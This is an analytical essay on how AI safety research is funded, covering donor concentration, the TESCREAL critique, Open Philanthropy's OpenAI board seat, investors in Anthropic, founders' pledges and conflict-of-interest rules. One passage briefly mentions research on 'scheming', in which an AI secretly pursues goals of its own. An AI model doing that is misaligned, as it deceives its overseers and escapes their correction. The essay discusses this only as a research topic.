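Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that the AI safety community maintains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, which reinforce one another. They imagine a student who joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models, and only later notices how much the same community is shaping the views of companies, journalists and officials. They think the FTX Future Fund strengthened the community, but note that it carried on after the fund collapsed, which suggests that it didn't depend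 on any single donor. They chose not to examine other communities in depth, so their account can't show whether AI safety is more closed than AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased or unaccountable systems and has its own conferences and mentors.

### What surveys have asked

No survey seems to have asked researchers in these fields whether a donor's wishes changed their topic or their conclusions. The closest is *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. It examined why so few of these researchers collect data from people, for example through experiments or interviews. Respondents rated how much various obstacles had affected them, from 0 to 4. Lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3.

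Technical researchers scored lack of funding at 2.1, those who study AI in its social setting at 2.2, and those who work on governance at 2.6, but the differences were not statistically significant. One might expect a wider gap if donors had funded technical work and neglected the rest, though the question covered only research on people, which is expensive whoever does it. One interviewee had to drop a $300,000 study after losing a major grant, while another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000.

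Junior researchers in the interviews mostly felt pressure from their supervisors. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in" subjects they cared about while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research. Interviewees mentioned donors less directly. Bo and colleagues found most of their respondents at a conference where, according to a governance researcher with more than ten years' experience, "the safety groups have money and presence". Another interviewee, who reviews grant applications, had seen funders begin to include more social research.

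### The argument that donors captured the field

Critics broadly argue that a few donors share one worldview and fund people who share it too. They say those people then decide which of AI's dangers matter, and everyone with a different view gets less money and attention.

**A few donors with one worldview.** The fullest version of this criticism comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres. They ask why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly any intellectual task, and answer that the goal grew out of a set of connected ideologies with roots in eugenics. The acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in today's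 decisions. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the evidence, which consists of writings by leading figures, press investigations of who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Gebru and Torres name eight current and former billionaires who hold such views, including Thiel, Musk, Tallinn, Moskovitz, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and say that together they have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.

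This is partly right, since there were few donors and several early ones cared about transhumanism, as did Bostrom. An FHI researcher told Taillandier and colleagues that effective altruism continued transhumanism "in a much wider sense". But most of the tens of billions cannot have been grants for safety research. The large known funders gave less than $3 billion to AI safety from 2023 to 2026, even counting everything they expected to give this year. The rest must be mostly investments in companies and gifts to other causes.

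The donors also disagree about whether to halt AI, the question that matters most here. Thiel stopped supporting MIRI and now compares people like Yudkowsky to the Antichrist because they want to halt AI, while Tallinn funds campaigners who share that goal. A worldview that includes both men is too broad to predict which research either will fund. The history of an idea, however ugly, also does not show whether AI is dangerous or whether a grant changed anyone's work.

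Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how close donors and researchers have become. A small circle of funders linked to effective altruism supports many of the programmes that train new researchers. METR has hired people who used to work at Coefficient Giving and Longview, and it grew out of a group whose founder is married to one of Coefficient's senior advisers. Many researchers in Berkeley and San Francisco share offices, houses and friends with the people who fund them or whose models they test. Alex Altair of Dovetail, the agent foundations group, said it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than a stranger, whom he would have to vet.

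Defenders reply that donors have funded research they doubted. Open Philanthropy supported MIRI for years against the opinion of most of its advisers, and funded GPI while David Thorstad was publishing papers attacking the usual case for reducing existential risk. This refutes the claim that only believers get money, but most of the dissent that donors have supported comes from people who share their basic concern about AI. Open Philanthropy and MIRI, for example, disagreed about whether mathematics would help but agreed that advanced AI might be catastrophic. Thorstad's papers are the clearest exception, and they came from an institute that studied much more than AI.

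A second reply is that many researchers were worried before there was any funding. This is plainly true of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who were concerned before James Martin and Thiel gave them money. According to Transformer, many prominent researchers say that Yudkowsky's essays and Harry Potter fan fiction drew them in. The reply is weaker for these later recruits, since Yudkowsky was working at an institute that depended on donations. It also leaves open whether donors decided whose worries turned into careers. Many people may have had other concerns about AI in 2005 and found nobody to fund work on them.

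Insularity causes problems even if nobody's motives are in doubt. Transformer quotes researchers who think that work on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals of its own, may be repeating the mistakes of scientists who taught apes sign language 50 years ago and saw what they hoped to see. Most of the papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the popularity of one kind of interpretability research on Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Much of that research went ahead without recorded grants, so the grantmakers' share of the blame is doubtful. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient, so the article is slight evidence that people can criticise this circle while receiving its money.

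**Influence on policy priorities.** In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023) described this as covert influence by an organisation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported critics' fears that it would shift policymakers' attention to long-term risks. A few days later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) found that several well-funded AI policy groups had appeared in the city within months. Most were linked to effective altruism, and some wanted limits on the development of advanced models.

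These reports show who paid and where the fellows worked, but not what the fellows persuaded anyone to do. ChatGPT had by then made AI a pressing subject even for politicians who had never met a fellow. Still, Open Philanthropy's own staff think this sort of work matters. Luke Muehlhauser, posting on the EA Forum as lukeprog, argued that most concrete progress on the worst risks came from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples include the network of government AI safety institutes, a draft European code of practice, AI companies' safety policies and controls on chip exports. Many of these people must have worked for governments and companies. Critics who worry about quiet influence would find this account more alarming than reassuring. Muehlhauser was answering misconceptions among rationalists and effective altruists about his team's grants, and arguing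 that public campaigning is only a small part of what is needed.

He also wrote that many of those involved had read about AI risk years earlier. This is the same reply as before, and it is about as convincing. The fellows probably did not adopt their views for the salary, but without it fewer of them would have worked in Congress, and who works there matters a great deal in politics.

The European non-profit AlgorithmWatch argues in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that fear of superintelligence has pushed aside questions such as democratic governance. As evidence that resources follow this framing, it cites OpenAI's grants for controlling superhuman AI, Britain's Alignment Project and $336 million from Open Philanthropy. The $336 million matches the total of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants up to 2024, so it covers nearly a decade.

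A critic who claims that money was diverted would have to show where it would otherwise have gone. Taillandier and colleagues have some evidence on this. An FHI fellow told them that effective altruists once ranked charities by the cost of saving a life, and that malaria and deworming charities ranked highest. Those charities looked less valuable once enormous numbers of future people were counted. An Open Philanthropy researcher said the movement's leaders had moved towards existential risk and might seem out of touch with other members. If AI safety took money from anyone, it was more likely from malaria charities than from scholars of algorithmic bias, whom these donors had never planned to support on a large scale.

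Those scholars also have other backers, including the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations. Amazon and the US National Science Foundation set up a $20 million programme on fairness in AI. This refutes the claim that a few donors control all research on the harms of AI, but not the more modest claim that someone who thinks existential risk is a distraction can expect little from the field's largest donors. Nobody has published comparable totals for the two kinds of research, so it is unclear which has more money overall.

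### Two groups that seldom write together

Counts of published papers give a rough idea of whether safety research has crowded out ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected all the papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for words typical of the two fields, and had a language model remove irrelevant results. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 about both. The count includes two conferences devoted to ethics, and it leaves out forum posts and arXiv-only papers, where safety researchers publish a lot of their work. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that donors' money has made ethics a marginal subject.

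The study's main finding is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one field. The figure needs some care. Roytburg and Miller also give separate figures: 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers, both lower than the overall one. Let $s$ and $e$ be the numbers of collaborations inside safety and inside ethics, and $c$ the number between them. If $s/(s+c)=0.735$ and $e/(e+c)=0.682$, then $s\approx2.77c$ and $e\approx2.14c$, and the overall share is

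$$\frac{s+e}{s+e+c}\approx\frac{4.92}{5.92}\approx0.831$$

The three percentages therefore fit together exactly if the calculation ignores everyone who has published in both fields. Those people make up 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network, or 51 per cent, and the network contains only authors with at least two papers. The separation is real among the other 49 per cent, who have published in only one field, since random pairing would put only about half of their collaborations inside one field.

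The study also does not measure funding. Safety and ethics researchers come from different disciplines and use different methods, so they would probably have formed separate groups regardless of who funded them. Having separate donors may have kept them apart for longer. Researchers could test this with a joint grant programme by comparing the winners' later co-authors with those of applicants who narrowly missed a grant.

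### Fear of losing money

In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER published a paper that criticised the study of existential risk for lacking a rigorous and safe method. When it came out, they reported that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it. Those arguments were partly about whether donors in effective altruism would then refuse to fund the pair and their institutes.

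Their claim concerns what people expected donors to do, which may have had little to do with what donors would have done. The risk also differed between the two institutes, because FHI relied heavily on Open Philanthropy while CSER had many medium-sized funders. The usual reply is that the paper did appear, and that Open Philanthropy later offered prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI. Those are good reasons to doubt that donors punish criticism, but they don't show that researchers felt safe, since many of Kempner's scientists censored themselves although none had lost a grant.

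Other critics within effective altruism later made the same complaint. When asked for examples, they replied that criticisms people are afraid to publish can't be cited. This is true, but there would also be few examples if nobody were afraid, so the shortage isn't evidence either way. Several people in the discussion said they had kept quiet about particular issues to protect their access to grants and events. Because they chose to come forward in an online argument, their accounts don't show how common the problem is.

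Moskovitz's withdrawals and SFF's reversal over John Wentworth give researchers some grounds for caution. Neither case involved a scholar criticising a donor's ideas in a paper, which Cremer and Kemp feared would harm the scholar. But researchers cannot be sure what donors will tolerate, so cautious ones may hold back more than they need to.

The most explicit testimony of self-censorship in AI safety comes from a former employee of a company, OpenAI. He told Transformer anonymously that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. "It definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on", he said. Unlike an employer, a foundation that has already paid a general support grant usually can't block a paper before publication. So a researcher who leaves such a company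 for a donor-funded non-profit may well gain freedom, even if she now worries about her next grant.

### Technology companies and AI ethics

Researchers who study AI ethics face a similar question about their own funding. For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) checked the published CVs of the tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards from 14 technology companies. They reported that 58 per cent of the faculty who worked on AI ethics had received such funding.

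That is 19 people out of 33. The Abdallas could not establish the funding of another 16, so the share among all 49 could be anywhere from 39 to 71 per cent. They counted people as working on ethics if they had published at least one paper on it since 2015, and as funded if a company had ever given them an award. Including past jobs, internships and doctoral fellowships raises the figure to 32 of 33. The result is less striking when compared with the study's other figures. Among computer scientists with known funding, companies had funded 52 per cent overall and 58 per cent of those who worked on AI of any kind, which is about the same share as for the ethicists.

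The Abdallas think that company money and repeated contact influence researchers without anybody intending it, and they stress that they are not questioning anyone's integrity. They may be right, but the 58 per cent figure measures how many people had been exposed to the money, not how it affected them. A similar count at MIRI, METR or Redwood would be close to 100 per cent, because donors pay for nearly everything there, and it would not show what those researchers would have done otherwise either.

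The paper compares the companies with the tobacco industry, whose research council gave well over $100 million to independent scientists. The industry's lawyers refused to fund proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous, and steered much of the money to subjects such as the basic biology of cancer. A lot of the science was good, but the industry gained because it kept the scientists it paid busy with questions other than the dangers of smoking.

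A donor to AI safety could have a similar effect without corrupting any results, by funding some questions and not others. But the donors' motives differ from those of tobacco companies, which made money if the public doubted their critics. Most of the donors in this history stood to gain nothing from research such as theorems about logical uncertainty, although some own parts of AI companies, which gives critics a stronger argument. Donors are also hard to sort into the two camps. Eric Schmidt, who now funds AI safety research, took advice on which academic AI ethicists his foundation should fund, according to reporting that Abdalla and Abdalla cite.

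Historians know what the tobacco industry intended because lawsuits forced it to release its files. No court has forced AI safety donors to do the same, but Open Philanthropy's internal write-ups arguing for its grants would be comparable evidence. A researcher could compare them with its public grant pages to see which considerations were left out, and whether these ever included an applicant's opinions.

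## Donors who own parts of AI companies

Several AI safety donors own, or once owned, shares in the companies that the research concerns. Their conflict of interest is a milder version of the one tobacco companies had when their money kept scientists from studying the product they sold. Other donors own no shares but have sat on AI companies' boards or have close relatives at the companies. These ties are fairly easy to document, but their effects on grants are much harder to show.

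### A seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board. It received no shares, because OpenAI was then a non-profit. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), it paid $10 million a year for three years with no restriction on use. Holden Karnofsky took the board seat and, with one other director, oversaw OpenAI's work on safety and governance. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal. It expected to gain more from the partnership than from the work the money funded. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

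The grant was 60 times what Open Philanthropy had given MIRI the year before. Open Philanthropy reasoned that AI safety would matter most if transformative AI came within 20 years, and that in that case a leading laboratory would probably affect the outcome far more than groups that only studied the risks. It named OpenAI and DeepMind as the laboratories that best fitted this description, and said it relied largely on its technical advisers for that judgement.

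Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this on the grant page, which OpenAI's staff reviewed before publication. The advisers were right that OpenAI would become important, so their employment there does not seem to have misled anyone on that point. Their employment gives more reason to doubt Open Philanthropy's other judgement, that OpenAI's leaders shared its values.

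Critics objected at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the sum was too small to matter much to OpenAI, which must therefore have wanted the endorsement. Open Philanthropy hoped that a leading laboratory would lend legitimacy to safety research. Both may have happened. The grant could have persuaded young researchers worried about AI that OpenAI was a good place to work, and machine learning experts that safety was a respectable subject.

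A later discussion on the EA Forum, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, casts doubt on whether OpenAI sold the seat. One participant recalled that Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, had not much minded whether Open Philanthropy joined, and said that young organisations often give seats to major backers. If so, OpenAI would probably have gone ahead at about the same scale without the grant. Another participant pointed out that it is hard to show what any one director changed.

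Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined that year and was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Directors worried about governance could vote to remove him, but they could not make the decision last against opposition from staff and investors. The episode is weak evidence about the grant's effect, because Toner might have joined the board without it. Open Philanthropy's own test was whether the partnership had made "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", and applying it would require board minutes or candid accounts from former directors.

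### Tallinn, Moskovitz and Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with five former colleagues in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million from investors including Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Swiss funder now called Macroscopic. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX later bought non-voting shares for $500 million. Much of the early money for a company building advanced AI therefore came from people who were also funding research on the dangers of that technology.

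Tallinn invested because he thought AI was a threat. By 2023 he had put more than $100 million into over 100 young companies, including DeepMind, to "displace money that doesn't care", according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. He told the physicist Steve Hsu that he also wanted a voice in these companies, and that he always stayed a small investor to avoid speeding them up. But he led Anthropic's first funding round, which is hard to reconcile with that claim, though the sum was small by the industry's later standards.

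Tallinn's voice as an investor turned out to be of limited use. When Hsu asked Tallinn whether he had visited Anthropic and told Amodei to stop, he replied that he did not try because it wouldn't work. In the same interview he called experiments at the frontier of AI "completely reckless". He told Semafor that "Plan A failed", and complained about people who worried in private but avoided acting in public.

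People often ask Tallinn why he invests in something he fears. In an online comment, he replied that critics are usually wrong to suppose that AI would have moved much more slowly without him, but he conceded that the criticism is fair under functional decision theory. Suppose ten investors who worry about AI each consider putting $10 million into a $100 million round, and ordinary investors would supply up to $40 million if there were room. If one worried investor refuses, someone else takes her place and the company still raises the full $100 million. If all ten refuse, it raises only $40 million. Under causal decision theory, each should consider only the effect of her own refusal, and so should invest. But if the ten reason alike, each should choose under functional decision theory as if she were choosing for all ten, so she has to consider what happens if they all refuse.

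Tallinn noted that his own policy was in practice correlated with Moskovitz's and the Future of Life Institute's, so the example is relevant to real donors. The disagreement then depends on how much other money was available in 2021. If ordinary investors would have supplied the whole $100 million, even a joint refusal would have achieved nothing. Anthropic had raised $1.45 billion by July 2023, according to Vox, and the first round was less than 9 per cent of that. This suggests that plenty of other money existed, though investors may have been more willing to invest once the company had staff and a model to show them. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who helped develop the ideas behind functional decision theory, turned down a chance to invest. He did not regret it when a reader later estimated the missed return at about 350 times the investment, partly because he doubted he could find uses for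 the money that would not do more harm than good.

Cari Tuna told Forbes India's *Change agents* that Moskovitz invested when Anthropic and OpenAI both stressed safety above all, before it was obvious that such laboratories would make money. Neither the couple nor their foundation owns any of OpenAI. In early 2025 they moved their Anthropic shares to a non-profit so that any large profit would go to philanthropy and nobody would suspect a conflict of interest. Forbes valued the shares at $500 million that November. If Forbes based that estimate on a valuation of Anthropic no higher than the $380 billion it reached in February 2026, the shares would have been worth about $2 billion or more when the company went public, ignoring dilution and any sales.

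After the transfer, Moskovitz and Tuna cannot grow richer from Anthropic. But their philanthropy may still benefit from the company's success, because the non-profit has more to give away when Anthropic does well. They have not disclosed which non-profit received the shares, so outsiders can't check who controls it, whether it has sold them or whom it supports. The transfer covered only the Anthropic shares, but Meta, the source of much of Moskovitz's fortune, also develops AI.

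Open Philanthropy also had a link to Anthropic's board. In July 2023, Vox reported that Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, represented the first-round investors on the board. His grants funded research on how governments should regulate AI companies, including the one he was helping to direct. Anthropic planned to pass his seat to a trust that would eventually choose three of the company's five directors. The trustees receive modest pay and no shares, so they have no reason to put the share price first, but they are less clearly independent of the donors. One of the first five trustees, Kanika Bahl, ran Evidence Action, a charity that has received $206 million from Moskovitz and Tuna for clean water, deworming and similar work.

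### What has been promised and what has been paid

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity, and KSL estimates that the pledge is worth $112 billion at that valuation, which implies that they own about 9 per cent of the company together. In February, when Anthropic was valued at $380 billion, Transformer estimated the pledge at $37.8 billion. Its estimated value roughly tripled in nine months, although the founders had not pledged any more of their equity, and it could fall as easily. A 10 per cent drop in the share price would reduce it by $11.2 billion, six times what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026.

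The table lists promises and payments separately. Its figures come from KSL, Manifund and a Coefficient Giving announcement, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026). The last row is included only for comparison because none of that money is for AI.

| Source | Amount | How far it has got | For AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion at the opening price | Pledged | Share unknown |
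| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, about $75 billion | Planned | Share unknown |
| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | $815 million | Nearly $200 million paid by late September | Some |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | Over $130 million | Close to final in June; no list by 1 November | Some |
| Coefficient Giving, through GiveWell | $4.5 billion for 2026–28 | $373 million granted so far in 2026 | None |

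Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees have also promised to donate, but they can't use most of their shares until spring 2027. Some already have cash, because in February the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of equity with shares of its own. A charity that accepts shares owns part of Anthropic until it sells them, so a safety group that accepted them would have the same conflict of interest as its donors.

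Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving across all causes. Donors may give less than they intend. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency.

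Nobody knows what share will go to AI safety. One of Anthropic's founders was about to give to a government savings programme for children. The Next Web reports that the company itself has committed $200 million to work with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in non-profits, neither of which is obviously safety research. Moskovitz and Tuna are a useful guide because they have cared about AI for longer than almost any other large donors. Up to 2024, about 12 per cent of Open Philanthropy's grants went to AI safety. If Anthropic's founders gave the same share, AI safety would receive about $13.4 billion. Over ten years, that would be more per year than Coefficient expects to commit to AI in 2026.

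### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is even wealthier on paper. Its 26 per cent stake in OpenAI's business is worth roughly $130 billion, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*. By late September it had paid out nearly $200 million, about 0.15 per cent of the stake's value. An early round of grants gave $40.5 million to groups working on civic engagement and job training. Don Howard, who heads a Californian foundation, called it "an embarrassingly small amount".

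By September of its first year, the foundation had announced $815 million in commitments, approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid less than $200 million. Its goal of $1 billion within a year refers to approved agreements, so it could reach the goal before paying out most of the money.

AI safety is only part of the foundation's AI resilience programme, which also covers defence against biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. In June the foundation said it would announce the programme's first grants soon. It had published no list by 1 November, and safety researchers have no way to apply for funding. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell whether it funds people who criticise OpenAI.

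Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the programme. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026), and by the middle of the year the foundation had not found an executive director. A director who sits on both boards would have duties to OpenAI when asked to approve a study of dangerous flaws in its models. A 1 per cent fall in OpenAI's value would also cost the foundation $1.3 billion, more than its spending goal for the year. However, the foundation has hired Michael Belinsky, who led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences and knows the academic researchers. His funding choices, once public, will be better evidence of the foundation's independence than its management structure is.

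### Would an owner pay to slow a company down?

The argument from conflict of interest applies even to honest donors. Some safety work could make an AI company less valuable, such as campaigns to pause development, stricter liability laws, or research showing that a product is unsafe. A donor whose wealth depends on the company has a reason to find this work unconvincing and to prefer research that makes products more reliable. If enough of the money comes from such donors, researchers drift towards work on reliability. Transformer quotes an EA Forum member who expected donors from the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

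Founders who pledge to give their money away still have a conflict of interest. If a new law reduced Anthropic's value by 20 per cent, the founders' pledge would fall by about $22 billion, money that could have saved a very large number of lives. A founder who cared only about doing good could therefore sincerely conclude that the law was a mistake.

However, the strength of the argument depends heavily on the size of the stake. The same law would have cost Moskovitz and Tuna's non-profit about $100 million at Forbes's 2025 valuation, or about half of one per cent of the roughly $21 billion the couple had elsewhere. The argument is therefore fairly weak for Moskovitz, at least financially, but strong for the OpenAI Foundation and for Anthropic's founders, whose fortunes are mostly shares in the company.

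There is also a respectable case for a safety donor to own AI shares, which effective altruists call mission hedging. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that a dollar of safety work does three times as much good if progress is fast. A dollar in AI shares becomes $2 if progress is fast and nothing if it is slow, while a dollar in ordinary shares stays at $1 either way. The average amount of money is the same, but the average amount of good is

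$$\tfrac12(2\times3)+\tfrac12(0\times1)=3 \quad\text{with AI shares, and}\quad \tfrac12(1\times3)+\tfrac12(1\times1)=2 \quad\text{without.}$$

AI shares pay out when the money is most useful. The calculation in favour of owning them leaves out the harm done if they bias the donor's judgement, or if other people believe they do. It also assumes that buying the shares does not speed up AI.

The best-known accusation concerns Coefficient Giving. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, has said publicly that Coefficient does not fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer, which Coefficient funds, reported this and wrote that PauseAI and MIRI were unlikely to get much money from Anthropic's staff either.

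Coefficient's call for proposals on AI governance has no heading for pausing or limiting AI development, which fits the accusation. But Karnofsky was wary of regulation five years before Anthropic existed, so the organisation's caution predates the shares. Muehlhauser's preference for quiet work over public campaigns could also explain the omission. He had served on Anthropic's board, so he might be expected to hold that view, but it might also be right.

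Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic, yet in 2026 both made grants through SFF to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the kind of work Anthropic does. This is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that donors with a stake in an AI company won't fund its opponents. But SFF's evaluators recommended both grants, so Moskovitz's grant is weak evidence of how Coefficient's staff choose what to fund. Both grants were also tiny compared with those for technical research.

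The Next Web argues that the money will come from the same few companies whether it arrives as founders' shares, employees' shares or corporate budgets. A crash in AI shares would then cut most sources of safety funding at once, as the fall in cryptocurrency and technology shares did in 2022. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He sees philanthropy as a natural source of guardrails because governments move slowly. But guardrails funded by AI fortunes are not fully independent of the companies they are meant to restrain.

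### What the safeguards cover

Coefficient wants to invest in several companies that do safety work, possibly hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Its newest safeguard, announced on 22 October 2026, is a commitment to give away the equity it receives from such investments in AI and biosecurity. The equity will go to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The commitment is meant to keep Coefficient's AI policy work independent of any company that a policy might affect.

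This policy goes further than most investors would, and it gives up the benefit of hedging. It applies only to future investments by Coefficient and Good Ventures, and only "by default", which allows exceptions. It does not cover the Anthropic shares held in the undisclosed non-profit or anything Moskovitz owns personally.

The policy separates Coefficient from the companies completely only if Coefficient leaves its other malaria grants unchanged. If it planned to give the malaria charity $300 million in cash and the charity received $100 million in shares, Coefficient could give $200 million in cash and spend the other $100 million on something else. It would then still gain from a high share price. Nothing suggests that it intends this. It has just committed $2 billion to GiveWell's malaria programme, and the charity has told its supporters that the shares will produce no cash for some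 time.

Coefficient Giving has separate rules for personal ties. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might overlap with their work, and to update the list every year. The organization's lawyers decide whether to tell the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or take the person off the grant. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The policy generally discourages them from joining the boards of non-profits, especially grantees, so a seat like the one Karnofsky took at OpenAI would now need an exception.

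The public summary covers staff and does not mention Moskovitz or Tuna, who can reject a recommendation. The lists are also internal, and grant pages no longer disclose such relationships, as the page for the OpenAI grant did. Daniela Amodei is now Anthropic's president, and her husband, Karnofsky, works there too. He left Open Philanthropy in 2024, so the policy no longer applies to him, though many of the people he hired and worked with still choose grants.

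Astralis, a British and Swedish funder, has the strictest rule on where its money comes from. It refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees, and from governments and political parties active in AI policy. It has more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. This suits its plans, which include work on overseeing AI companies. As Manifund describes it, however, the rule would still allow donations from investors who hold AI shares but don't work in the industry, such as Tallinn and Moskovitz. The rule also prevents Astralis from accepting money from what may become the field's largest source of new funding.

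None of these rules covers donations that recipients only hope to receive. Anthropic's safety policy, revised in February 2026, recommends that outside bodies review companies' safety claims and requires reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged that many employees share a social circle with the likely reviewers and "could be a major source of donations" for them. A reviewer could meet the requirement and still know that a harsh report might annoy several hundred potential donors. METR, which Transformer thought was one of the intended reviewers, needed outside donors in 2026 to unlock most of its SFF grant, so it had a reason to look for new ones.

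Coefficient is in a similar position. Semafor describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new AI fortunes. Eight days after announcing its equity policy, Coefficient named Joe Huston to lead the expansion of its advisory service for major philanthropists. Anthropic's founders and staff are among the most likely clients, which gives Coefficient a reason to stay on good terms with them even if it never owns shares in the company.
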